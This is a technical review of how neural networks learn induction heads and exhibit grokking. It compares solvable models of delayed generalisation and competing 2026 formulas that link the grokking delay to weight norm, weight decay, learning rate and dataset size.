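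In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, a network trained on fewer than about 94 chains left the plateau by memorising them instead of forming an induction head. When they slowed the learning of first-layer attention to the previous state by reducing its gradient, without changing what the network computed, this threshold roughly doubled. Which circuit forms can therefore depend on which is learned faster, even when the architecture and data can support both.

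### From small tasks to language models

In the tasks studied, these interventions show that a few strengths are enough to produce the drop and that interactions between parts of the circuit cause much of the plateau, but other networks may learn differently. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 reduction to a wider class of tasks and finds that several circuits can sometimes solve the same task. The initial weights then determine which circuit the network learns, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. The paper proves that training stays within the reduced description if it starts there, but the evidence that ordinary training approaches it is experimental.

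Language models also contain feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Most of these reduced models omit them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from each of eight small open language models impaired copying, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. Removing a whole block may disrupt much besides copying, so these numbers do not measure how much the block contributes to the copying mechanism.

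*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) masked 95% of a language model's training samples in a 100-step window around the drop, and induction heads still developed. The samples that most influenced the heads were spread evenly over training. A special batch of data is therefore unlikely to have triggered the drop, which is consistent with a gradual build-up before it. All the reduced models include such a build-up, so the experiment is not evidence for one over another.

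The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is also weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots of training. They also suggest that, at the bump, a model may instead learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other in-context mechanisms at the same time. Preventing only induction heads from forming during a large training run would help distinguish these possibilities. If most in-context learning still appeared at the usual time, another mechanism would have to account for it.

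## Different models that reproduce grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) first described the effect in small transformers that learned to complete tables of arithmetic operations. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained on half of the table and had to fill in the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100% at close to a million. On a logarithmic time axis, the two accuracy curves rise steeply with a long gap between them, and all the models below are meant to reproduce this shape.

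Other details of the experiments help distinguish the models. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. That run used no weight decay. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes. The network also took longer to generalise when the training set was smaller. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time by 40–50%.

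### A linear model with an accuracy threshold

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced similar accuracy curves with a model that has no hidden layer. A linear teacher with weights $T$ labels $N$ examples, each with $d$ independent Gaussian inputs, and a linear student with weights $S$ learns from them. With one output and $D=S-T$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\eta\Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = D^\top\Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \|D\|^2,$$

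where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training examples. With unlimited data, $\Sigma$ would be the identity and the two losses would be equal. In a finite sample, the inputs happen to vary very little in some directions. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss, so they shrink slowly, but they count fully in the test loss.

If $\nu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $D_i$ the initial errors along its eigenvectors, then

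$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \nu_iD_i^2e^{-4\eta\nu_it}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i D_i^2e^{-4\eta\nu_it}.$$

Late in training, the training and test losses fall at nearly the same exponential rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$, where $\rho=d/N$. For $\rho=0.9$ the factor is about 380. If $\rho>1$, some eigenvalues are zero and the student never learns the teacher completely. The predicted losses matched simulations with no fitted constants.

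To turn this regression into a classification task, Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold $\epsilon$, a definition they take from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). The errors on test examples are Gaussian with variance $L_{\text{test}}$, so the test accuracy is

$$\operatorname{erf}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L_{\text{test}}}}.$$

With one output, the loss has to fall about 170-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. The rise is much sharper with many outputs, because the squared error averaged over outputs is then similar for all examples. With 50 outputs, the loss only has to fall by a factor of 1.7. For 50 outputs, $\rho=0.9$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the equations give these values:

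| Steps | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0050 | 97% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0033 | 100% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.0021 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.0015 | 100% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 0.0010 | 100% | 49% |
| 70,000 | 0.00075 | 100% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.00053 | 100% | 100% |

Between 30,000 and 70,000 steps, test accuracy jumps from 3% to 94% while the test loss only halves. Nothing special happens in the student at that time. With a threshold of 0.004, the jump would come at about 7,000 steps in the same run. Levi and colleagues conclude that a jump in accuracy may be an artefact of the measure and need not mark a change from memorising to understanding.

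This doesn't fully explain the original observation, because the linear model's test loss can only fall, whereas in the modular division run it rose for most of the delay. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) show in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* that a linear classifier can reproduce that rise. All their examples have the same label, so the classifier should rely on its bias and ignore the inputs. If the training inputs almost fit on one side of a plane through the origin, the classifier uses them for a long time anyway, and its test loss rises before it comes to rely mainly on the bias. With Gaussian inputs, this happens when $d/N$ is just below 1/2.

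### Embeddings that form a pattern

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explain generalisation by the geometry of the network's embeddings, the vectors $E_i$ that represent the input symbols. Their simplest network adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the network has learned $6+8=14$, and that $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$. The decoder then receives the same vector for $5+9$ as for $6+8$, so it answers correctly even if it has never seen $5+9$.

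Any two training examples with the same answer push the embeddings towards such an equality. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the real loss with an effective loss, the average squared violation of these equalities. If $R$ lists the embeddings, suitably normalised, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -HR,$$

where the matrix $H$ depends on which examples are in the training set. Two eigenvalues of $H$ are always zero, because shifting or rescaling all the embeddings preserves the equalities. If only those two are zero, the embeddings end up evenly spaced on a line and the network can generalise. The third-smallest eigenvalue determines how long this takes.

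For addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a transition when the training set contains about 40% of the examples. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same point and, as predicted, formed the pattern sooner with more data. The predicted times and paths agreed only qualitatively with those of the networks.

The effective loss leaves out the decoder, so it doesn't explain why training accuracy rises first. To explain this, Liu and colleagues vary the learning rates and weight decay. If the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it can memorise the training answers before the pattern forms. Constraining the decoder should therefore shorten the delay before generalisation. Strong dropout in the decoder did shorten it in a transformer learning addition modulo 53, which then generalised in under 1,000 steps.

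This equation has the same form as the one for the linear student. In both, the slowest nonzero rate falls as the training set shrinks, and extra zero rates prevent full generalisation below a critical size. A plot of delay against dataset size would therefore be weak evidence for either account. Recording the embeddings is more informative. Liu and colleagues could predict the simple network's overall accuracy well from its embeddings, and this test can't be run on a model without embeddings.

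### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that two circuits compete inside the network. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the right answer for any input. The network's scores for the possible answers are

$$o = w_Mo_M + w_Go_G,$$

where $w_M$ and $w_G$ are the strengths of the memorising and generalising circuits. The training loss favours larger scores for the correct answers, while weight decay penalises the weight norm. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, the one that needs less weight norm to produce the same scores. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

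To show that these conditions suffice, Varma and colleagues simulated the strengths of the two circuits, replacing each circuit with a fixed lookup table. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so how fast it was learned depended on its starting values, as in a two-layer linear network. The simulation reproduced grokking. Test loss stayed high when they made the generalising table less efficient, and generalisation wasn't delayed when both tables were learned at the same speed. Because they chose the efficiencies and speeds, the simulation doesn't show that real networks meet the conditions.

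Their predictions about dataset size are a stronger test. A memorising circuit needs more weight norm for each additional example but a generalising circuit doesn't, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. This size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. If a network that has generalised continues training on a dataset below the critical size, it should return to memorising, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network may generalise only partly. Their experiments confirmed these predictions, and one network near the critical size levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

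### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to late changes in the hidden features. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, in the lazy regime, and only later learns features that suit the task. They demonstrate this with

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h+\frac q2h^2, \qquad y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2,$$

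where $y$ is the target. The network has to discover the direction $\beta$. The output scale $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is, because when $\alpha$ is large, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. The constant $q$ sets how well the initial features suit a quadratic target.

With $d$ inputs, a completely lazy network needs about $d^2/2q$ examples to generalise, while a network that learns features needs a number proportional to $d$. For $d=100$ and $q=1/2$, that is 10,000 examples compared with some multiple of 100. A network that starts out lazy can grok when the number of examples is between these two sizes. With too little data it cannot generalise, and with enough data its test loss follows the training loss from the start.

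Kumar and colleagues trained this network by plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked, and its weight norm rose during training. The weight norm also rose in a two-layer network learning modular arithmetic. They measured the delay using loss instead of accuracy, because accuracy on a regression task depends on the chosen threshold. Increasing $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and decreasing $\alpha$ removed it. Changing $\alpha$ alone also removed grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition.

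These interventions support the proposed cause, but they don't entirely isolate laziness in networks with weight decay, because a larger output scale also reduces the weight norm needed to produce a given score. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two effects. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then weak weight decay slowly moves the network towards a solution with a smaller norm while still fitting the data. It notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay.

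### Ridge regression and other linear cases

Weight decay can produce an even longer delay in a model with no features to learn. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, when there are more weights than examples. Directions in weight space that no training example touches have no effect on the training loss. If $\theta_\perp$ is the part of the weights in those directions, then

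$$\frac{d\theta_\perp}{dt} = -\lambda\theta_\perp,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The student soon fits the data, but its random initial weights in the other directions continue to spoil its predictions until they decay. Xu and colleagues proved that the student overfits early, that its test loss then stays high for as long as one likes if $\lambda$ is small enough, and that it eventually generalises. They define all three stages by the loss, so the choice of an accuracy threshold can't explain the delay.

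During the delay in their regression experiments, the student only had to forget its initial weights to succeed. A test loss of 0.01 counted as success. The student had 1,000 inputs of variance 1/1,000, and the teacher's weight norm was 1, so a student that always predicted zero would have had a loss of only 0.001. The theorem also allows stricter thresholds if there are enough examples.

The size of the delay can also depend on which test examples the researcher chooses. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained linear classifiers without weight decay on two separable classes. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the updates. If one class has more of these than the other, the bias $b$ moves away from its correct value of zero. This displaces the boundary by $|b|/\|w\|$, a distance that shrinks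 very slowly because $\|w\|$ grows only logarithmically.

For four datasets, Vedantam and colleagues predicted final biases of 0.144, 0.092, 0.049 and 0, and measured about 0.14, 0.085, 0.045 and 0. Accuracy on ordinary test examples reached 100% within about 100 passes through the data, but accuracy on examples very close to the boundary recovered only after about 100,000 passes. They state that they did not observe grokking in its usual form, since the delay appeared only in this specially chosen test set.

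### Separating the causes in a bilinear model

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model in which initial weights, signal strength, weight decay and sample size have separate effects. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$, one informative input equal to $sy$, and $d$ inputs $z$ of pure noise. The network computes

$$f = uv\,(sy) + w\cdot z.$$

With $n$ training examples and $d$ slightly smaller than $n$, the noise weights $w$ quickly fit almost all the training labels through chance correlations. The useful part, $c=suv$, grows slowly because the signal strength $s$ is small and because $u$ and $v$ multiply each other. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, then after the noise weights have settled,

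$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx 2s(1-\rho)\,c(1-c) - 2\lambda c, \qquad \rho = \frac dn.$$

Without weight decay, this is the logistic equation again. As $c$ approaches 1, the noise weights shrink and test accuracy rises. Simulations with 400 examples agreed with the predicted times.

The growth of $c$ depends only on the product $s(1-\rho)$, so a weak signal can look like a shortage of data. For example, one network has $s=0.01$ and 360 noise inputs, and another has $s=0.005$ and 320 noise inputs. Both have 400 examples and no weight decay, and both start at $c=0.001$. The equation gives the same curve for $c$ in both, and test accuracy reaches 95% at about $t=4{,}250$ in the first and $t=4{,}050$ in the second. Doubling the number of examples would distinguish them, because $c$ would initially grow 5.5 times as fast as before in the first network and 3 times as fast in the second.

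### Where the predictions differ

| Model | What changes slowly | Without weight decay | With less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear student (Levi and colleagues) | errors in directions with little variation | still groks | longer delay, then incomplete learning |
| Embeddings (Liu and colleagues) | arrangement of the embeddings | can still grok | longer delay, then failure |
| Circuits (Varma and colleagues) | strength of the generalising circuit | this mechanism is absent | memorising circuit wins below a critical size |
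| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | hidden features | still groks | failure if there is too little |
| Ridge regression (Xu and colleagues) | initial weights that the data do not affect | never generalises | training data fitted sooner, so longer delay |
| Bilinear (Gning and Dohmatob) | strength of the useful input | still groks | longer delay, then failure |

Removing weight decay is the clearest of these tests, and the best-known run of Power and colleagues already used none. Neither ridge regression nor the circuit account, as Varma and colleagues state it, can explain that run. A modified circuit account might, because on separable data the usual classification losses slowly favour solutions with a large margin relative to their norm even without weight decay, at least in linear classifiers. This argument does not extend to the networks of Kumar and colleagues, who used squared error.

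Weight decay was necessary in other experiments. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. The grokking disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity. The regression experiment used only two training points and required unusual initial weights, so we can infer little from it about how common this kind of grokking is.

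The effect of dataset size is much less informative, because several of the models predict longer delays with less data. Ridge regression can also produce ungrokking, although ungrokking looks more specific to competing circuits. Suppose a student has learned a teacher's 100 weights exactly and then trains on only 99 examples with very weak weight decay. No example constrains the weights in the one remaining direction, so their component in that direction decays to zero. If the teacher's weight norm is 1 and the inputs have unit variance, the test loss typically rises to about 0.01. If a prediction counts as correct when its loss is below 0.001, test accuracy falls from 100% to about 25%. The final accuracy does not depend on the strength of the decay, provided it is weak.

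So ungrokking, a sharp critical size and insensitivity to the strength of weight decay do not establish that a network contains competing circuits. The student's answers could help distinguish the two explanations, because in ridge regression they lose only the part that the missing direction supplied, whereas in the simulation by Varma and colleagues the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers.

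### One phenomenon or several

The solvable models include counterexamples to each of the single explanations that some researchers propose for grokking. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking can occur in any model that trades error against complexity, though they don't claim that every case works this way. Several of the models above grok without an explicit complexity penalty. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation that leaves the network in the lazy regime. But the linear student of Levi and colleagues has no hidden features and never leaves that regime. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs close to a critical point, such as where a model can only just fit its training data. But the ridge regression proof also covers models with far more weights than examples,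 which are far from that point.

In each of these models, test performance depends on a quantity that changes slowly and has little effect on training accuracy. This explains why the accuracy curves look alike, but it doesn't identify the quantity or predict what would make it change faster. For example, weight decay makes the student in ridge regression generalise, but in the bilinear model with $s=0.01$ and $\rho=0.9$, a weight decay of 0.001 stops the model from learning the useful input at all. These opposite effects are strong evidence that more than one mechanism can produce the curve.

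Some explanations of grokking on modular arithmetic may be compatible. A transformer that leaves the lazy regime has to change its hidden features, and it can do so by arranging its embeddings in a circle. The same change could be part of building a generalising circuit. Freezing the embeddings at their random initial values would help distinguish these accounts. If the network still grokked, the pattern in the embeddings could not be the cause, but later layers might still be learning features or building a circuit.

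## Rival formulas for the length of the grokking delay

A model can reproduce the shape of the grokking curve without predicting how many steps the delay will last in a real network. In 2026, researchers published several formulas for that number that differ in which variables they include. In one, the delay depends on the logarithm of the squared weight norm. In another, it grows exponentially with the norm, and a third leaves the norm out. These differences reflect a dispute about whether the weight norm controls grokking or just tends to change at the same time.

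### A norm that shrinks to a threshold

Most of these experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. Each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds an update based on the gradient. Suppose that after memorisation these updates no longer affect the squared weight norm, $V=\|\theta\|^2$. Each step then multiplies $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, which is close to $e^{-2\eta\lambda}$, so

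$$V(t) = V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the value at memorisation and $t$ counts steps from there. If the network generalises when $V$ falls to some threshold $V_*$, the delay is $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_*)/(2\eta\lambda)$.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a law of this kind in March. In May, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, added a correction factor $\kappa$, because the norm shrank more slowly under AdamW than the simple argument predicts:

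$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*}.$$

With $\kappa=0.24$, $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and $V_{\text{mem}}/V_*=4$, the delay is $1.386/0.00048$, or about 2,900 steps. Without the correction ($\kappa=1$), it would be about 690. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, but the norm ratio would have to rise from 4 to 16 to have the same effect.

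The empirical constant $\kappa$ combines two effects. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the updates stay fairly large even when the gradient is tiny. These updates increase the norm while weight decay reduces it, so $V$ settles at a positive value instead of zero. A straight line fitted to $\log V$ then underestimates the initial decay rate. In the fully connected network, the norm approached its resting value at 0.86 times the textbook rate, but the straight-line fit gave a $\kappa$ of only about 0.2.

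This may also explain why the March paper's fitted decay rate for AdamW is $1.41\eta\lambda$, while the May paper's value of $\kappa$ implies $0.48\eta\lambda$. Fits in the May paper that allowed a positive resting value gave rates from about 0.6 to 1.7 times $\eta\lambda$, a range that includes the March figure.

### What the May predictions tested

In May, Truong and colleagues calibrated the formula on one setting, with $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and arithmetic modulo 97. Ten runs gave $\kappa=0.252$ and $V_*=2{,}501$, the median squared norm when test accuracy reached 50%. For each new run, they measured $V_{\text{mem}}$ at memorisation and predicted how much longer the network would take to generalise.

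The formula's mean error was 17.7% over a 41-fold range of delays in 26 further runs of a one-layer transformer with other learning rates or weight decays. Grokking times at the calibration setting varied by about 20% between random seeds, so there was little room for improvement. Adding fully connected networks and other moduli raised the mean error to 23.3%. The error was largest at modulus 53, at about 70%. Even with the threshold measured at that modulus (1,203), the formula gives a delay of only about 3,600 steps, whereas the median run took 8,100 steps to grok.

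The test is strong evidence that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, which varied about 20-fold across the 26 runs. It is much weaker evidence for the logarithmic dependence on $V_{\text{mem}}/V_*$, because that ratio ranged only from about 4.1 to 6.5 across fifteen settings of the one-layer transformer. Over that range, the logarithm varies by a factor of 1.33 and the square root by a factor of 1.26, so a square-root law would have made similar predictions. A pooled regression on the logarithm of a related norm ratio had an $R^2$ of just 0.08.

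A rule that leaves out the norm predicts the delay almost as well. At the calibration setting, the formula gives a delay of about $3.1/(\eta\lambda)$. If we use this expression unchanged at the nine test settings, its predictions differ from the median grokking times by about 21% on average, although medians are easier to predict than single runs.

A further experiment counts against using the norm to tell how close a network is to grokking. The researchers multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorisation, which lowered $V$ by 19%. According to the formula, this should have shortened the delay by about 420 steps. In three pairs of runs, the rescaled networks instead took a median of 80 steps longer than the unmodified ones, with a 95% interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. The explanation in the May paper is that the weights also have to change direction, and shrinking them all equally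 doesn't do that. In both the unmodified and rescaled runs, the weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorisation by the time the network grokked.

### Holding the norm in place

In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues tried to test the norm's causal role directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. The March, May and June papers share three authors, so they do not independently confirm one another.

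The researchers first trained a fully connected network on addition modulo 59 and recorded its weight norm when it grokked, which was about 55. This value hardly changed when they varied the amount of training data. They then repeated the runs, but after memorisation they rescaled the weights at every step to keep the norm at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at grokking. The network grokked at every norm they tried. These are the median grokking times, in steps, for the lowest and highest learning rates:

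| Held norm $\rho$ | $\eta=0.001$ | $\eta=0.008$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

They describe the increase by

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}.$$

Repeating the experiment with moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave a shared exponent $\alpha\approx7.5$, with $R^2=0.996$. This fit has a separate constant for each modulus, so it uses five parameters to describe twelve medians.

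The paper's headline result is that the norm changes the grokking time about 19-fold. This is the measured ratio over the whole range from 0.85 to 1.30, $27{,}925/1{,}492\approx18.7$, but the exponential law does not hold over all of that range. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the law predicts a factor of $e^{7.5\times0.3}\approx9.5$, close to the measured 9.0. Between 0.85 and 1.30, it would predict a factor of about 29, well above the measured 18.7.

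The exact form is hard to determine over such a narrow range. In the first column of the table, the first three medians fit an exponential in $\rho^2$ slightly better than one in $\rho$. But at $\rho=1.30$, the $\rho^2$ fit predicts about 51,000 steps and the $\rho$ fit about 39,000, both well above the measured time. Results from a finer sweep of the norm at modulus 59 fit an exponential in $\rho$ up to $\rho=1.25$, with $R^2=0.994$.

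Two controls make the experiment more convincing. Holding the norm at $\rho=1$ barely changed the grokking time, so the repeated rescaling does not itself cause the delay. Rescaling the weights once and then training without constraining the norm also had little effect, because the norm drifted back. The delay appeared only when the researchers held the norm high throughout.

A third control is weaker because it compared only weight decays of 1 and above. Truong and colleagues say that weight decay cannot reproduce the slow runs because no setting of it reaches norms of 63 to 71, but elsewhere in the paper they report that a network with $\lambda=0.3$ grokked at a norm of about 63, which corresponds to $\rho=1.15$.

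### Two laws for two situations

The logarithmic and exponential laws don't conflict, because the first gives the time a freely shrinking norm takes to reach a threshold, while the second gives the time to grok when the norm is clamped so that it cannot shrink. Clamping also cancels weight decay, because weight decay multiplies all the weights by the same factor and the rescaling then undoes it. The second law therefore has no equivalent of the $1/\lambda$ in the first.

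One way to try to join the laws is to assume that a network progresses towards generalisation at a rate $1/T(\rho)$, where $T(\rho)$ is the clamped grokking time at its current norm $\rho$, and groks when its total progress reaches 1. Because $T$ falls steeply as the norm falls, nearly all the progress happens at the lowest norms the network has reached, so the norm at grokking looks like a threshold.

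With $\alpha=7.5$, this joint model predicts that tripling the rate at which the norm shrinks lowers the apparent threshold by about 13%. In freely trained networks, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 lowered it from about 55 to 49, or 11%. The model is less accurate for changes in the learning rate. An eightfold increase should speed up shrinkage eightfold but speed up grokking with the norm clamped only about threefold, so the norm at grokking should fall by roughly 11%. In runs with $\lambda=3$, however, it changed by less than 1% over a tenfold range of learning rates.

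In the May paper, Truong and colleagues also froze the norm at its value at memorisation, which gave a more extreme result than the June clamp. None of the three frozen networks grokked within 30,000 steps, while three unmodified networks grokked after roughly 2,000 to 4,000. Switching off weight decay at memorisation also prevented grokking in all three runs. In both experiments, the weights turned only 10–13° by the end.

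The May researchers concluded that the norm has to shrink, but the June results suggest that the frozen networks may only have needed more time. On the scale used in June, the frozen norm was about $\rho=2.2$, far above the highest value in the clamp experiment. At $\rho=1.30$ the network already took about seven times as long as at $\rho=1$, and the May experiment's budget of 30,000 steps allowed for a slowdown of only about 7 to 15 times. Some of the June runs also looked like failures until the researchers extended the budget.

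But the June results don't fully account for the freeze. The May transformer used LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the activations to a standard size. In June, the researchers clamped one group of weights at a time in a transformer with LayerNorm, and holding the output weights' norm high delayed grokking at most about twofold. The May freeze held all the weights together and at a much higher norm, so it would take a longer run to tell whether the freeze delays grokking or prevents it.

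### A power law without the norm

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted the settings of a run directly, without asking what happens inside the network. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for fully connected networks learning modular addition and division. Of these runs, 356 finished and 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. The fit to those 297 was

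$$T_{\text{grok}} \approx \frac{C}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.50}\,H^{0.27}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $H$ is the network's width and $D$ is the fraction of examples used for training. Its $R^2$ was 0.732, or 0.821 with interactions between the settings and a term for the task. These values can't be ranked against the 0.996 from the clamp, which describes medians from a much narrower set of conditions.

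The exponents of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are well below the value of 1 in the logarithmic law, but part of the difference may come from the method. Kataria's formula predicts the total time to grok, including memorisation. If memorisation takes 500 steps and the delay after it falls from 1,000 steps to 100, the total falls only from 1,500 to 600. The fit also omits the 59 runs that never grokked. Fewer than 60% of runs grokked at the lowest weight decay, so this omission removed many of the slowest runs there and probably made the effect of weight decay look smaller.

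The effect of the amount of training data is a more serious problem for the logarithmic law. In Kataria's fit, doubling the training fraction makes grokking about four times as fast. The logarithmic law has no term for data, so the amount of data could matter only through $V_{\text{mem}}$, $V_*$ or $\kappa$. The May predictions did not test this, because every modular-arithmetic run used 40% of the examples. In the June experiments, the norm at grokking stayed almost the same when the training fraction went from 30% to 65%, so a change in $V_*$ is an unlikely explanation, at least in that network.

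Kataria also tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a substantial delay, the norm was lower at grokking than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. Squaring this gives 0.18, close to the average $V_*/V_{\text{mem}}$ of 0.195 in the May transformers. But the norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06).

### A race between memorisation and generalisation

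Song and Ye (2026) argue in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that a network groks if it can memorise the training set before it finds the general rule. The delay should therefore disappear when generalisation is faster than memorisation.

They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded the generalisation time, $T_{\text{gen}}$, as the number of passes through the data until test accuracy reached 99%. To measure memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random labels carrying the same amount of information. With no rule to find, a network can only memorise, and $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the time it takes to do so. For a network with $P$ parameters and modulus $p$, the fitted formulas were

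$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{-0.45}P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{15.5f},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the network's estimated storage capacity that the dataset would fill. The fits had $R^2$ values of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale. Small networks generalised without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data, because memorising was slower.

This framework predicts which networks grok but doesn't predict how long the delay lasts. Across ten moduli, the size at which the measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking became consistent, though the crossing size was typically about 48% too large. The fitted formulas also implied that no network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Song and Ye found consistent grokking at some sizes for moduli 173, 181 and 191, but at none of the sizes in their main sweep for 193,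 197 or 199. This result is better evidence for the race than the original fits, because those fits used only moduli up to 139.

Song and Ye measured the effect of weight decay in a separate set of runs and found $T_{\text{gen}}\propto\lambda^{-0.51}$. They conclude that $T_{\text{gen}}\propto 1/(\eta\lambda)$ cannot be the complete law. The table shows what each formula predicts when one setting doubles, with the clamp results for comparison.

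| Formula or experiment | Time it describes | $\lambda$ doubles | $\eta$ doubles | Training data double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | memorisation to grokking | × 0.50 | × 0.50 | no term |
| Kataria's regression | start to grokking | × 0.64 | × 0.71 | × 0.24 |
| Song and Ye | start to generalisation | × 0.70 | not fitted | not fitted |
| Norm clamped at $\rho=1$ | start to grokking | no effect | × 0.71 | not tested |

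The choice of accuracy threshold can account for differences as large as these. In a simpler network trained on the full dataset at each step, Song and Ye found a weight-decay exponent of $-0.54$ when they defined generalisation as 99% test accuracy, but $-0.94$ when they defined it as 50%. Normalisation also changed the exponent, which in another version of that network was $-0.94$ without normalisation and $-0.45$ with full normalisation.

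Song and Ye are cautious about interpreting such exponents. They also measured how fast the components of the solution grew with different amounts of training data, using only one run for each amount, and describe the fitted slope as "not evidence sufficient to select a unique causal explanation". They are similarly cautious about their memorisation formula. A simplified model, in which learning one example disturbs others, gives an exponent between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted values of 11.1 and 15.5. But they made this comparison after seeing the data and have not measured the amount of interference the model assumes.

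### Does the weight norm cause grokking?

Several observations seem to support a causal threshold. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises and argues that this fall is enough to explain grokking. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found similar norms at grokking in five networks of the same width, with a spread of 14.5%. Changing the activation function affected how quickly a network reached that norm more than it affected the norm itself. But if the June exponent applied to these networks, even a 14.5% difference in a norm held fixed would change the grokking time threefold.

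Other experiments show that networks can grok without a falling norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi trained networks on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay. The networks grokked even though the norm rose throughout training, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo produced grokking without weight decay by making the initial weights eight times larger. They also cite an earlier *Omnigrok* experiment in which networks with enlarged initial weights grokked while the norm stayed constant.

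A falling norm isn't enough to predict generalisation either. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of equal depth trained on different amounts of data. They generalised very differently, but their norms followed nearly the same smooth decline.

In the June paper, which replies to these objections, Truong and colleagues no longer claim that a network must reach a particular norm. In their account, the norm at grokking looks like a threshold because weight decay usually brings networks to about that value on the way, and a higher norm slows grokking but does not prevent it. This allows a network to grok while its norm rises. The account also predicts that networks without weight decay should grok sooner if their norm is stopped from rising after memorisation, which could be tested.

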